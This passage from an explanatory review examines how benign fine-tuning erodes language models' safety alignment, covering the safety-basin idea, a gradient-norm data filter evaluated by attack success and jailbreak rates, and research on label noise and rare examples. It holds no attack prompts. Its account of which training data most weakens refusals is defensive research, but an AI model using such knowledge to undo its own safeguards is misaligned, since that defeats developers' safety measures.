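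In a follow-up closer to benign fine-tuning, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) aligned models and then trained them on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Safety fell here too, and it fell faster when the alignment data had been narrow, for example when every refusal followed one fixed template. Conversely, models they had trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps on benign data. They argue that elasticity is an incomplete explanation, because some trace of the original alignment survived even after measured safety had returned to its starting level. Models at that point relearned safe behaviour faster if their original alignment had lasted longer.

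### The safety basin and VISAGE

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, looked at alignment geometrically. They took an aligned model with parameters $\theta$, picked a random direction $d$, moved the parameters along it and measured the attack success rate $S$ at each point:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha d)$$

They scaled $d$ in each layer to match the norm of that layer's parameters, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ the random change is half the size of the layer itself. For small $\alpha$, the four chat models they tested stayed about as safe as before. Past a certain point, safety collapsed almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat safe region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge tests instead declined gradually from the starting point.

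They summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random changes of different sizes:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,\,a)}\left[100 - S(\alpha)\right], \quad \text{for } S(\alpha) < 100$$

Suppose the attack success rate is 0% at the centre, 10% at $\alpha = \pm 0.2$ and 100% at $\alpha = \pm 0.4$. The condition on the right removes the two outer points, so the score is the average of 90, 100 and 90, or 93.3. If the outer points counted as zeros, the score would be 56. Read literally, the formula measures the basin's depth and is barely affected by its width. Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, while Bach and colleagues describe it as a measure of the basin's volume.

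It's unclear whether the VISAGE score predicts what fine-tuning will do. Peng and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-chat has a higher score than Vicuna-7B (85.3 against 73.3) and was slightly safer after training on ten harmful examples, with an attack success rate of 85.2% against 89.2%. This compares only two models, and both were very unsafe after training. They also point out that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path of training. *AsFT* (2025) adds that the basin is much narrower in harmful directions than along the alignment direction, so an average over random directions can hide the dangerous ones.

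Bach and colleagues combine the two ideas. Elasticity pulls the model towards its pretrained state, which lies outside the basin, and the basin's steep edge makes large steps risky. A single large update could carry the model over the edge, but it might stay inside if the updates are many and small. Small steps in the same direction can add up, though, and on this point Bach and colleagues rely on their experimental results and offer no proof.

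### How the filter selects examples

The filter works on each batch during training:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Keep the examples whose loss is within one standard deviation of the batch's mean loss. This leaves about 68% of them, the share expected for a bell curve.
3. Compute the gradient norm of each remaining example and find the median.
4. Train on the examples whose norms are closest to the median, up to a quota of 20% of the original batch.

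The loss step comes first partly to save time, because examples that fail it never need a gradient calculation. Bach and colleagues also regard very low losses as a sign of memorised text and very high ones as outliers. Here is an invented batch of ten:

| Example | Loss | Gradient norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out a sentence | 0.3 | – | Dropped for low loss |
| Summarise a paragraph about bees | 1.4 | 2.1 | Dropped |
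| Write a long story about a lighthouse | 1.6 | 1.4 | Dropped |
| List five uses for baking soda | 1.8 | 3.6 | Kept |
| Explain how a bicycle stays upright | 2.0 | 3.1 | Kept |
| Is a whale a fish? "No" | 2.2 | 9.0 | Dropped |
| Suggest three names for a bakery | 2.5 | 4.3 | Dropped |
| Is copper a metal? "Metal" | 2.8 | 12.5 | Dropped |
| Capital of Australia? "Canberra" | 4.4 | – | Dropped for high loss |
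| A question about volcanoes, answered with a soup recipe | 6.0 | – | Dropped for high loss |

The mean loss is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.54, so the filter keeps examples with losses between 0.96 and 4.04. Seven examples pass. Their median norm is 3.6 and the quota is two, so the model trains on the baking soda and bicycle examples. The bakery names example narrowly misses selection. The filter rightly discards the soup recipe, but it also discards the correct answer "Canberra".

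Both steps are relative to the batch. The filter keeps 20% of every batch and discards the rest, even if nothing in the batch is wrong or all its gradients are large. Datasets of multiple-choice questions, where the answers can be very short, probably have a high typical gradient norm compared with Dolly, but the filter will still keep the examples in the middle. If large gradients undo alignment, some of the examples it keeps should do so too.

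### Training on a fifth of Dolly

The first experiment tests the hypothesis more directly than the filter does. Bach and colleagues scored the 15,000 examples in Dolly by gradient norm once, using the aligned model before any fine-tuning. They then chose 3,000 examples in one of three ways: those with the largest norms, those closest to the median, or a random sample. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each set for three epochs.

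| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B attack success | Llama-3.1-8B VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The order is the same for both models and both measures, and all the sets are the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the order. On the 520 test requests, the difference between random and moderate data is about 36 unsafe replies for Qwen2.5 and 25 for Llama. Bach and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs here, so it is hard to judge how much another random sample would have changed the numbers. They also write that moderate selection raised attack success by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, but for Qwen2.5 it rose from 2.1% to 5.8%, a factor of nearly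 2.8.

To look for reversion, they measured how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the aligned one.

| Training data | Qwen2.5: KL to pretrained | Qwen2.5: KL to aligned | Llama: KL to pretrained | Llama: KL to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

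Large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But Dolly's style could also explain this result. Its answers are human-written, so they may read more like pretraining text than a chat model's own replies do. If so, any training that teaches that style more strongly would move the model towards the pretrained one, whether or not it affected anything specific to safety. The comparison also omits the aligned model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what fraction of the way back to its pretrained version each model moved.

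### Four tasks in sequence

The second experiment uses the filter itself. Bach and colleagues trained three chat models on Dolly, then GSM8K, then MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions), then SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions), using LoRA for one epoch per task. They compared the filter with ordinary fine-tuning, a random sample and three established methods. A KL penalty discourages predictions that differ from the aligned model's, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA keeps the changes for each new task orthogonal to the earlier ones.

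These are the attack success rates on AdvBench, averaged over the stages of training and three random seeds:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% ± 13.6 | 44.2% ± 22.5 | 16.6% ± 7.7 |
| Random sample | 31.1% ± 14.3 | 31.9% ± 23.3 | 11.8% ± 5.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5% ± 13.4 | 43.6% ± 21.6 | 17.8% ± 7.0 |
| EWC | 17.4% ± 6.7 | 40.2% ± 11.8 | 14.1% ± 3.1 |
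| O-LoRA | 16.5% ± 19.7 | 23.3% ± 28.0 | 6.8% ± 6.5 |
| Gradient filter | 10.2% ± 7.1 | 18.3% ± 17.3 | 6.0% ± 5.4 |

The filter has the lowest average for every model. The spreads are large, but Bach and colleagues attribute them mainly to differences between the four stages, so they shouldn't be read as ordinary error bars. Filtered Llama's spread of 17.3 around an average of 18.3 means it was far less safe at some stages than at others.

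Bach and colleagues emphasise the 3.6-fold reduction in attack success on Qwen2.5 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The random sample is a fairer baseline, because training on fewer examples changes a model less. Assuming the random sample was the same size as the filtered one, as it was in the first experiment, the filter itself reduced attack success by a factor of 3.0 on Qwen2.5, 2.0 on Qwen3 and 1.7 on Llama. Random sampling alone accounts for almost half of the improvement on Llama and Qwen3. When Alpaca replaced Dolly as the first dataset for Qwen2.5, random sampling accounted for about 70% of the improvement, reducing attack success from 39.8% to 19.0%, and the filter reduced it further to 10.4%.

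The theory doesn't easily explain the KL penalty result. If the problem is drift away from the aligned model, penalizing that drift should help, but it had almost no effect. The penalty may have been too weak, though.

The result on HarmBench is clearer. HarmBench contains both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. On Llama, the filter scored 5.0% (± 3.4), against 27.8% (± 3.7) for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.2% (± 5.6) for random sampling and 10.0% (± 1.4) for O-LoRA. Oddly, every method scored better on HarmBench than on AdvBench, which has no jailbreaks.

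The order of the tasks also made a big difference. When Llama trained on MedMCQA before GSM8K, attack success was 1.0% with the filter and 7.8% with random sampling. Another order gave 0.8% and 15.5%. Attack success was lower with the filter each time. But if these figures are averages over the stages like the original ones, random sampling in one order (7.8%) was safer than filtering in another (18.3%). The hypothesis doesn't explain why the order should matter so much.

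A further test casts doubt on how much the gradient step contributes. Bach and colleagues varied the quota on Qwen3 and found attack success rates of 2.7% when keeping 10% of each batch, 6.0% for 20%, 5.5% for 40% and 6.6% for 60%. They present this as a sign that the filter is robust. But at the 60% quota, the gradient step removes only about eight of every 100 examples, because the loss step has already reduced them to about 68. The result is still almost as good as with the default quota and well below the 11.8% for random sampling. Those eight may be the really harmful examples, or the crude loss step may account for most of the reduction in attack success. Bach and colleagues don't report a run with the loss step alone, which would settle the question.

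### What the filtered models learned

Filtering did little harm to average task scores. Across GSM8K, MedMCQA and SQuAD v2, models trained with the filter averaged 60.9% for Qwen2.5, 46.4% for Llama and 58.1% for Qwen3, compared with 59.1%, 46.5% and 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. These averages combine how well a model learned a new task with how well it retained the old ones, and the two moved in opposite directions.

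Look at MedMCQA accuracy just before and just after the models trained on it:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random sample | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% → 61.1% | 57.5% → 60.3% | 56.7% → 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% → 60.1% | 58.7% → 60.0% | 59.1% → 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5% → 59.4% | 55.2% → 58.3% | 54.7% → 55.1% |

With the filter, Qwen3 learned almost nothing from the medical questions and Llama got slightly worse. All three models learned more from a random sample, so a shortage of data doesn't explain these results. The filter seems to have removed the examples that contained the medical knowledge, or at least the ones that taught the models to pick the right option.

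The same stage produced the filter's most impressive result on forgetting. Training on MedMCQA cut Qwen3's GSM8K score from 76.6% to 44.1% under ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 69.9% to 67.4% with the filter. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence that large gradients cause forgetting and alignment loss through the same mechanism. That may be right, but a model that hardly learns the new task is also unlikely to forget much of the old one, and it could keep its refusals for the same reason. On SQuAD v2 the trade-off looks better, since the filtered Qwen models ended about six points above the ordinary ones.

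Multiple-choice training also makes safety harder to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on yes/no or multiple-choice answers can leave a model unable to write coherent free text, and that standard safety scores may then be misleading. Some replies after the MedMCQA stage may be too garbled for Llama-Guard's verdicts to be meaningful.

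The filter also adds much more training time than O-LoRA, 51% compared with about 3%. O-LoRA nearly matches the filter's safety on Qwen3, but it requires changes to how the model trains.

All of this evidence comes from benign data and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No adversary chose the examples, so the results don't show what would happen if someone deliberately wrote harmful examples with moderate gradients. Bach and colleagues' follow-up tests of clipping, low-gradient examples and gradient direction use the same small models.

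Bach and colleagues' paper became public in April 2026 and was published in July in the Findings of ACL, a language-processing venue. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique since. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that also uses gradients, but it doesn't list Bach and colleagues' paper among earlier data-selection methods for safety.

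In the nearest outside test, Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients pointed least towards harmful behaviour. Attack success was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. They selected examples by gradient direction, so the result doesn't refute a filter based on gradient size. But it shows that careful selection from a benign dataset can reduce the damage and still leave a model that answers about half of the harmful requests tested.

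## The view that high-loss examples are rare cases worth keeping

Some researchers think many high-loss examples are correct but of a kind that seldom occurs in the training data, so deleting them removes the cases the model has had the least chance to learn. A loss-based filter can drop the correct answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, just as it drops a soup recipe given as the answer to a question about volcanoes, because the model assigned both a low probability.

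A network might be trained to recognise birds from photos that nearly all show songbirds in trees. The exceptions include a penguin, correctly labelled "bird", and a frying pan given the same label by mistake. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.05 on both photos, both have a loss of 3.0, and any loss threshold that removes the frying pan also removes the penguin.

Filtering early in training helps against errors but is more likely to discard rare cases. Each training step follows the average gradient, so the network fits common examples first and rare ones later. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured the delay for an image classifier on data with a 3% minority. They trained it on the majority alone and then on all the data, and it needed 469 more epochs on average to settle on the solution for the full data. The delay is probably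 shorter in ordinary training, which mixes the groups from the start, but Co-teaching reaches its full drop rate by epoch 10, so it may still discard rare examples before the network has learned them.

### How a filter can delete most of a rare group

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 940 are common and correctly labelled, 40 are mislabelled, and 20 are correct but come from a rare group. An error rate of 4% is realistic, since *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites estimates of roughly 5% for real datasets. Assume that the mislabelled and rare examples have the same distribution of losses, and that all their losses are higher than those of the common examples. A filter that drops the 50 highest losses then takes 50 of these 60 examples. On average, the result is:

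| Group | Before | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| Mislabelled | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Rare | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The filter removes 5% of the data but 83% of the rare group. Deleting 50 examples at random would remove one rare example on average.

The developer may well not notice. If the test data has the same mix, the rare group makes up only 2% of it. If accuracy on that group falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only $0.02 \times 60 = 1.2$ points, or 12 extra mistakes in 1,000 test questions. The filter has also cut the share of wrong labels from 4% to 0.7%, which should improve accuracy on the other 98% of the test. If accuracy there rises by 1.3 points, the overall score still goes up slightly.

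This argument depends on rare and mislabelled examples having similar losses. If rare examples usually had lower losses than mislabelled ones, a well-chosen threshold could separate the two.

### Feldman's long-tail theory

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposes a theory of why the most accurate networks fit nearly every training label, including those of outliers and some errors. In this theory, each class is a mixture of subgroups, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. The distribution of subgroup sizes has a long tail, meaning a few subgroups are common and many are rare. A dataset therefore contains many subgroups with just one example each, and the model may not classify any members of such a subgroup correctly until it has learned that example.

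Feldman defines how much a training method $A$ memorises example $i$ of a dataset $S$ as

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model $h$ trained on the whole dataset gives the recorded label, and the second is the chance after training without that example. If the model gets the penguin right 95% of the time with the photo in the training data and 10% of the time without it, the memorisation score is 0.85.

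Whether memorising an example pays off depends on how common its subgroup is, and a single example doesn't reveal that. Suppose 1,000 training examples come from a population with 100 unusual subgroups, each making up a thousandth of it, and 3,700 outlier subgroups, each making up a hundred-thousandth. Common subgroups account for the rest. A subgroup of frequency $\alpha$ contributes exactly one of $n$ examples with probability

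$$n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$$

which is 0.368 for an unusual subgroup and 0.0099 for an outlier. The dataset should therefore contain about 37 lone examples of each kind. Learning one from an unusual subgroup adds up to 0.1 points of accuracy, while learning an outlier adds 0.001 at most. A model that learns all of them gains about 3.7 points, nearly all from the unusual half. It can't skip the useless half, because it has no way to tell which half that is.

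Feldman's main theorem generalises this. A model's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of lone examples that it fails to fit, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

This is the average frequency of the subgroups that contribute exactly one example. In the invented population it is about 0.0005. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third most common is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points of error.

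The theory supports keeping only some high-loss examples. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subgroup with plenty of correctly labelled members, the model can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Feldman recommends memorising a lone example as long as its recorded label is the most likely one. With two classes and a 10% labelling error rate, the expected error added by not fitting the example is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times what it would be with clean labels. The decision to keep an example therefore depends on whether other examples contradict its label, which can't be determined from a single loss value.

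A language model sometimes learns enough about a rare subject in pretraining that it doesn't need to memorise a lone example. In those cases the model should predict the answer fairly well, so the filter would keep the example anyway.

### Testing the theory by deleting memorised examples

Computing memorisation scores directly would mean retraining the network many times for every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with less computation. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared how often networks got an example right when they had trained on it and when they hadn't. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image helps with each test image. A high memorisation score means that networks trained without the example usually get it wrong, so a filter based on held-out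 loss would tend to drop the same examples.

On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. The difference isn't large, but one might have expected deleting the memorised images to help, since they include mislabelled images as well as unusual ones.

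A second experiment looked for the single examples that matter in the theory. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one test image. The pairs covered 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on only one training image. They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up about 2% of the training set at most:

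| Training data | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the 888 affected images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Without the paired images | 73.5% | 45.4% |

The score falls 27 points on the 888 affected images but 2.5 points overall, much as in the 1,000-example calculation. Nearly all of the overall drop comes from those images.

When one image in a pair had a very strong influence on the other, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or photos from the same shoot. Such pairs come from careless data collection and provide little evidence about rare kinds of object. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker than that, and those pairs mostly show similar-looking objects from different sources. On MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that discarding many correct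 MNIST digits did no harm.

Later work supports the theory but also qualifies it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the result as support. The survey also warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when the error rate is high, and that it's unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, notes that models probably memorise the whole tail, but only some of it helps on any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of features. If so, measuring their value only on test examples from the same subgroup would understate it.

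### What a model forgets first

Although one loss value can't separate errors from rare examples, more training might. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, propose this procedure:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it gives every recorded label, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
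4. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network never gives the recorded label again.

A network trained on one half of a dataset and then on the other quickly forgets wrong labels from the first half, because the second half contradicts them. If the first half contains a frying pan labelled "bird", the second half probably contains other pans with the right label, and training on those soon corrects the prediction. If the first half contains a penguin, the second half may contain no others. Training on the second half then doesn't push the prediction for that penguin towards any particular label, so the network forgets it slowly.

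Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model in which different groups have unrelated features. With high probability, there is a point in the second round of training when the model has forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If training continues indefinitely, the model also forgets the rare example and ends up guessing.

To test this on images, they built a dataset from CIFAR-100 in which each class had subgroups ranging from 500 images down to about 30. How long the network took to learn an image depended strongly on the size of its subgroup, but how long it took to forget the image hardly did. They also ran the test on movie-review sentences with BERT, a language model. The ten sentences they list among the first forgotten were all mislabeled, including "Lacks depth", which the dataset marked as positive.

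They then corrupted 10% of the labels in several datasets and measured how well different scores detected the errors. The table gives each score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch when the network learned it | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
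| Number of epochs correct, first round | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Total confidence in the label, first round | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Epoch when the network forgot it | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Total confidence, which is close to an average loss, did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and counting correct epochs did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100.

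The more important difference is in which correct examples each score removes by mistake. When Maini and colleagues deleted many of the images that the network had learned last, accuracy fell further than with random deletion, so these images were unusually valuable. Deleting the images that the network forgot first raised accuracy when the data contained errors, and lowered it less than random deletion when the data had none. Two filters can therefore detect errors equally well but differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy by removing correct examples.

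Second-split forgetting fails to separate mislabelled examples from rare ones when the errors are themselves in rare groups. Maini and colleagues moved the wrong labels in their synthetic data into groups with only a handful of examples. The network then forgot them about as slowly as the correct rare ones, because the second half of the data had almost no examples that contradicted them.

It may be common for an example to be both unusual and mislabeled. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes random slips by annotators, which are probably easy to fix, from errors on items that people find hard to classify, which seem harder to fix. Unusual items are often hard to classify, and Feldman thinks that wrong labels in most benchmark datasets are mainly on atypical examples.

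The method can also flag correctly labeled examples as errors. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. The second half was presumably full of airplanes against blue sky, and the network had learned to rely on the background, so it classified a horse against the sky as an airplane. When a rare example conflicts with a pattern in the rest of the data, forgetting time is no more help than loss. The second round also needs a suitable learning rate, because the network forgets almost nothing at a very low rate and can forget everything at a very high one.

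More recent scores don't remove the basic difficulty. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts the epochs in which the prediction disagrees with the label, which is essentially the inverse of the "epochs correct" score. The count varies much less from epoch to epoch than the loss does, and hard examples near the boundary between two classes tend to get middling counts. That helps with borderline cases, but a lone penguin that the network gets wrong for most of training would still look like a labeling error.

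The gradient norm seems to be a poor guide to label errors. *LiLAW* (2025) compares scores for detecting wrong labels on CIFAR-100 when half the labels are wrong. At epoch 3, the length of the error vector had an AUC of 0.92, and the full gradient norm had only 0.64. This is one dataset with artificial noise, but it's a reason not to assume that a gradient filter mostly removes mistakes.

### Giving high-loss examples another chance

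Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from the two possible reasons for a large loss: the label is wrong, or the example belongs to a rare group and the network has hardly trained on it. They modify Co-teaching so that it occasionally tries such examples. In simplified form, one version ranks examples by

$$\ell^* = \tilde{\mu} - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_t}}$$

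Here $\tilde{\mu}$ is the example's average loss with outliers removed, $t$ is the number of training steps so far, and $n_t$ is how often the filter has selected the example. $C$ controls the size of the bonus at that step. The filter keeps the examples with the lowest $\ell^*$, so examples it has selected less often are more likely to be kept.

Suppose $t = 20$ and $C = 0.5$. A common example with an average loss of 1.3 that the filter has selected 16 times gets a bonus of 0.26, which lowers its score to 1.04. A penguin with an average loss of 2.0 that the filter has selected once gets a bonus of 1.05, which lowers its score to 0.95, so it ranks ahead of the common example. If the penguin's loss then falls, the filter will keep selecting it.

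A mislabelled frying pan with the same history gets the same bonus. The method relies on the pan's loss falling more slowly after the trial, because other examples contradict its label. Xia, Liu and colleagues keep the bonus small for this reason. They report that the method outperforms standard selection methods, including on data with both wrong labels and uneven class sizes. But few examples contradict a wrong label inside a rare group, so the trial has the same weakness as second-split forgetting.

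Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, readmit high-loss examples on a schedule. An M-estimator, in this setting, is a training objective that gives less influence to extreme losses. One of those they use replaces the loss $L$ with $\ln(1 + L + L^2/2)$, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{1 + L}{1 + L + L^2/2}$$

This factor is 0.98 for a loss of 0.2, 0.56 for 2.3 and 0.35 for 4.6. Training alternates between two modes. The truncated mode ignores examples with losses above a threshold, as self-paced learning does. The other mode has no threshold and includes those examples at reduced weight. Self-paced learning eventually gives them full weight, but this method never does.

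Xia, Lu and colleagues also argue that a network can still learn something useful about images from a photo with a wrong label. They too report gains over several earlier methods. Alternating the modes limits the harm from both kinds of mistake, but it treats a penguin and a frying pan the same way if they have the same loss.

### Giving high-loss examples more weight

Research on minority groups often gives high-loss examples more weight instead of discarding them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, study models that rely on a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network can score well by using the background, but then fails on waterbirds over land. Their method trains an ordinary network for a limited time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a new network on data in which those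 examples appear several times.

They tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, in MultiNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments whether an online comment is toxic. The worst group is the one on which a model trained in the ordinary way performs worst.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
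|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose on every dataset, by 34 points on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.6 points. Judged by average accuracy alone, ordinary training would look better on every dataset.

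Liu and colleagues also report which examples the first network got wrong. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, a group that makes up 1.2% of the training data. Their figures imply that a filter that deleted all the errors would have removed most of this group but only about 5.5% of the data overall. The errors also included 94.7% of the worst group on CelebA, 67.1% on MultiNLI and 96.9% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues tuned the first network to make the final one do well on the worst group, so an untuned filter might catch fewer examples from these groups.

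The group an example belongs to seems to matter, rather than how hard the example is. When Liu and colleagues replaced every misclassified example on Waterbirds with a random one from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. High loss was useful for finding the rare group, but nearly any examples from that group would have worked.

The method still needs someone to know which groups matter. Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a small validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds, lower than with ordinary training, and to 40.6% on CelebA.

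Repeating high-loss examples also repeats the errors among them. In the dataset of 1,000, repeating all 60 high-loss examples ten times would raise the share of wrong labels from 4% to 26%. Oh et al. (2022) found this problem in practice in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*. With only 10% of labels wrong, methods that favour high-loss examples did worse on Waterbirds and CelebA because they concentrated on the errors instead of the minority groups. This is strong evidence against upweighting every high-loss example, but it doesn't support deleting them all.

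Oh and colleagues suggest selecting examples by the model's uncertainty, which they measure as the entropy of its prediction:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Unlike loss, the entropy of a model's prediction doesn't depend on the recorded label. Suppose a model is split evenly between "cow" and "camel" on a photo of a cow in a desert. The loss and entropy are both 0.69, the highest possible entropy with two classes. If an ordinary photo of a cow is mislabeled "camel", the model might be 99% sure of "cow", which gives a loss of 4.6 but an entropy of only 0.06. Ranking by loss therefore puts the mislabeled photo first, while ranking by entropy puts the desert photo first. For a simple linear classifier, the most uncertain examples are provably no more likely than average to be mislabeled, whereas high-loss examples are more likely to be.

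This works only if the model has low confidence in predictions that are likely to be wrong. A network that relies on the background may give 99% probability to "camel" for the cow in the desert, which then has the same loss and entropy as the mislabelled cow. Oh and colleagues therefore use a noise-resistant loss and a penalty on overconfidence to train the network that selects the examples. They report higher worst-group accuracy than that of methods that select by loss.

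In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) object to Just Train Twice and similar methods for a different reason. These methods often mistake minority examples for majority ones, so they must give the few they find a very large weight, which can amplify weaker shortcuts within that small set. Yang and colleagues instead cluster the network's outputs in the first few epochs, when a strong shortcut makes the majority and minority groups easy to separate, and sample more often from the smaller clusters. They report gains of up to 21.1 points in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods.

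A trusted reference set makes it easier to tell rare examples from mislabelled ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set of examples with group labels to weight the other training examples. When up to 40% of the labels on those other examples were wrong, accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly. Most correctly labelled minority examples received more weight than majority ones, while nearly all mislabelled minority examples received almost none. However, the experiment left the labels in the reference set clean, and developers can build such a set only for groups they already know about.

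## The view that gradient direction matters more than size

A trusted reference set can also help find examples that threaten safety. A developer who has some harmful requests and knows how the model should answer them can estimate whether training on a given example would make those answers more or less safe. On this view, a large gradient is dangerous only if its direction would make the answers less safe.

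Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score that rises as the model gets safer, and assume it is smooth enough to have a gradient. One training step on an example with gradient $g$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the score changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$S(\theta - \eta g) - S(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g \cdot \nabla S = -\eta\, \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \nabla S \rVert \cos\varphi$$

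Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The learning rate and $\lVert \nabla S \rVert$ are the same for every example at a given step, so examples differ only in their gradient norm and $\cos\varphi$. The norm limits how far the score can move, while the cosine determines what fraction of that distance it moves and whether it rises or falls.

Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and $\nabla S = (1, 0)$, and three invented examples:

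| Example | Gradient | Norm | Cosine | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant compliance with a dubious request | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| A refusal in wording the model never uses | (−8, 6) | 10 | −0.8 | +0.08 |
| A list of gardening tips | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.01 |

The compliant answer and the refusal have equally large gradients and opposite effects. A size filter with a threshold of 5 drops both. If the dataset also contains five gardening lists, training on everything changes the score by about −0.05. Training on only what the size filter keeps changes it by the same amount, because the two dropped examples would have cancelled each other out. Dropping only the compliant answer changes the score by +0.03.

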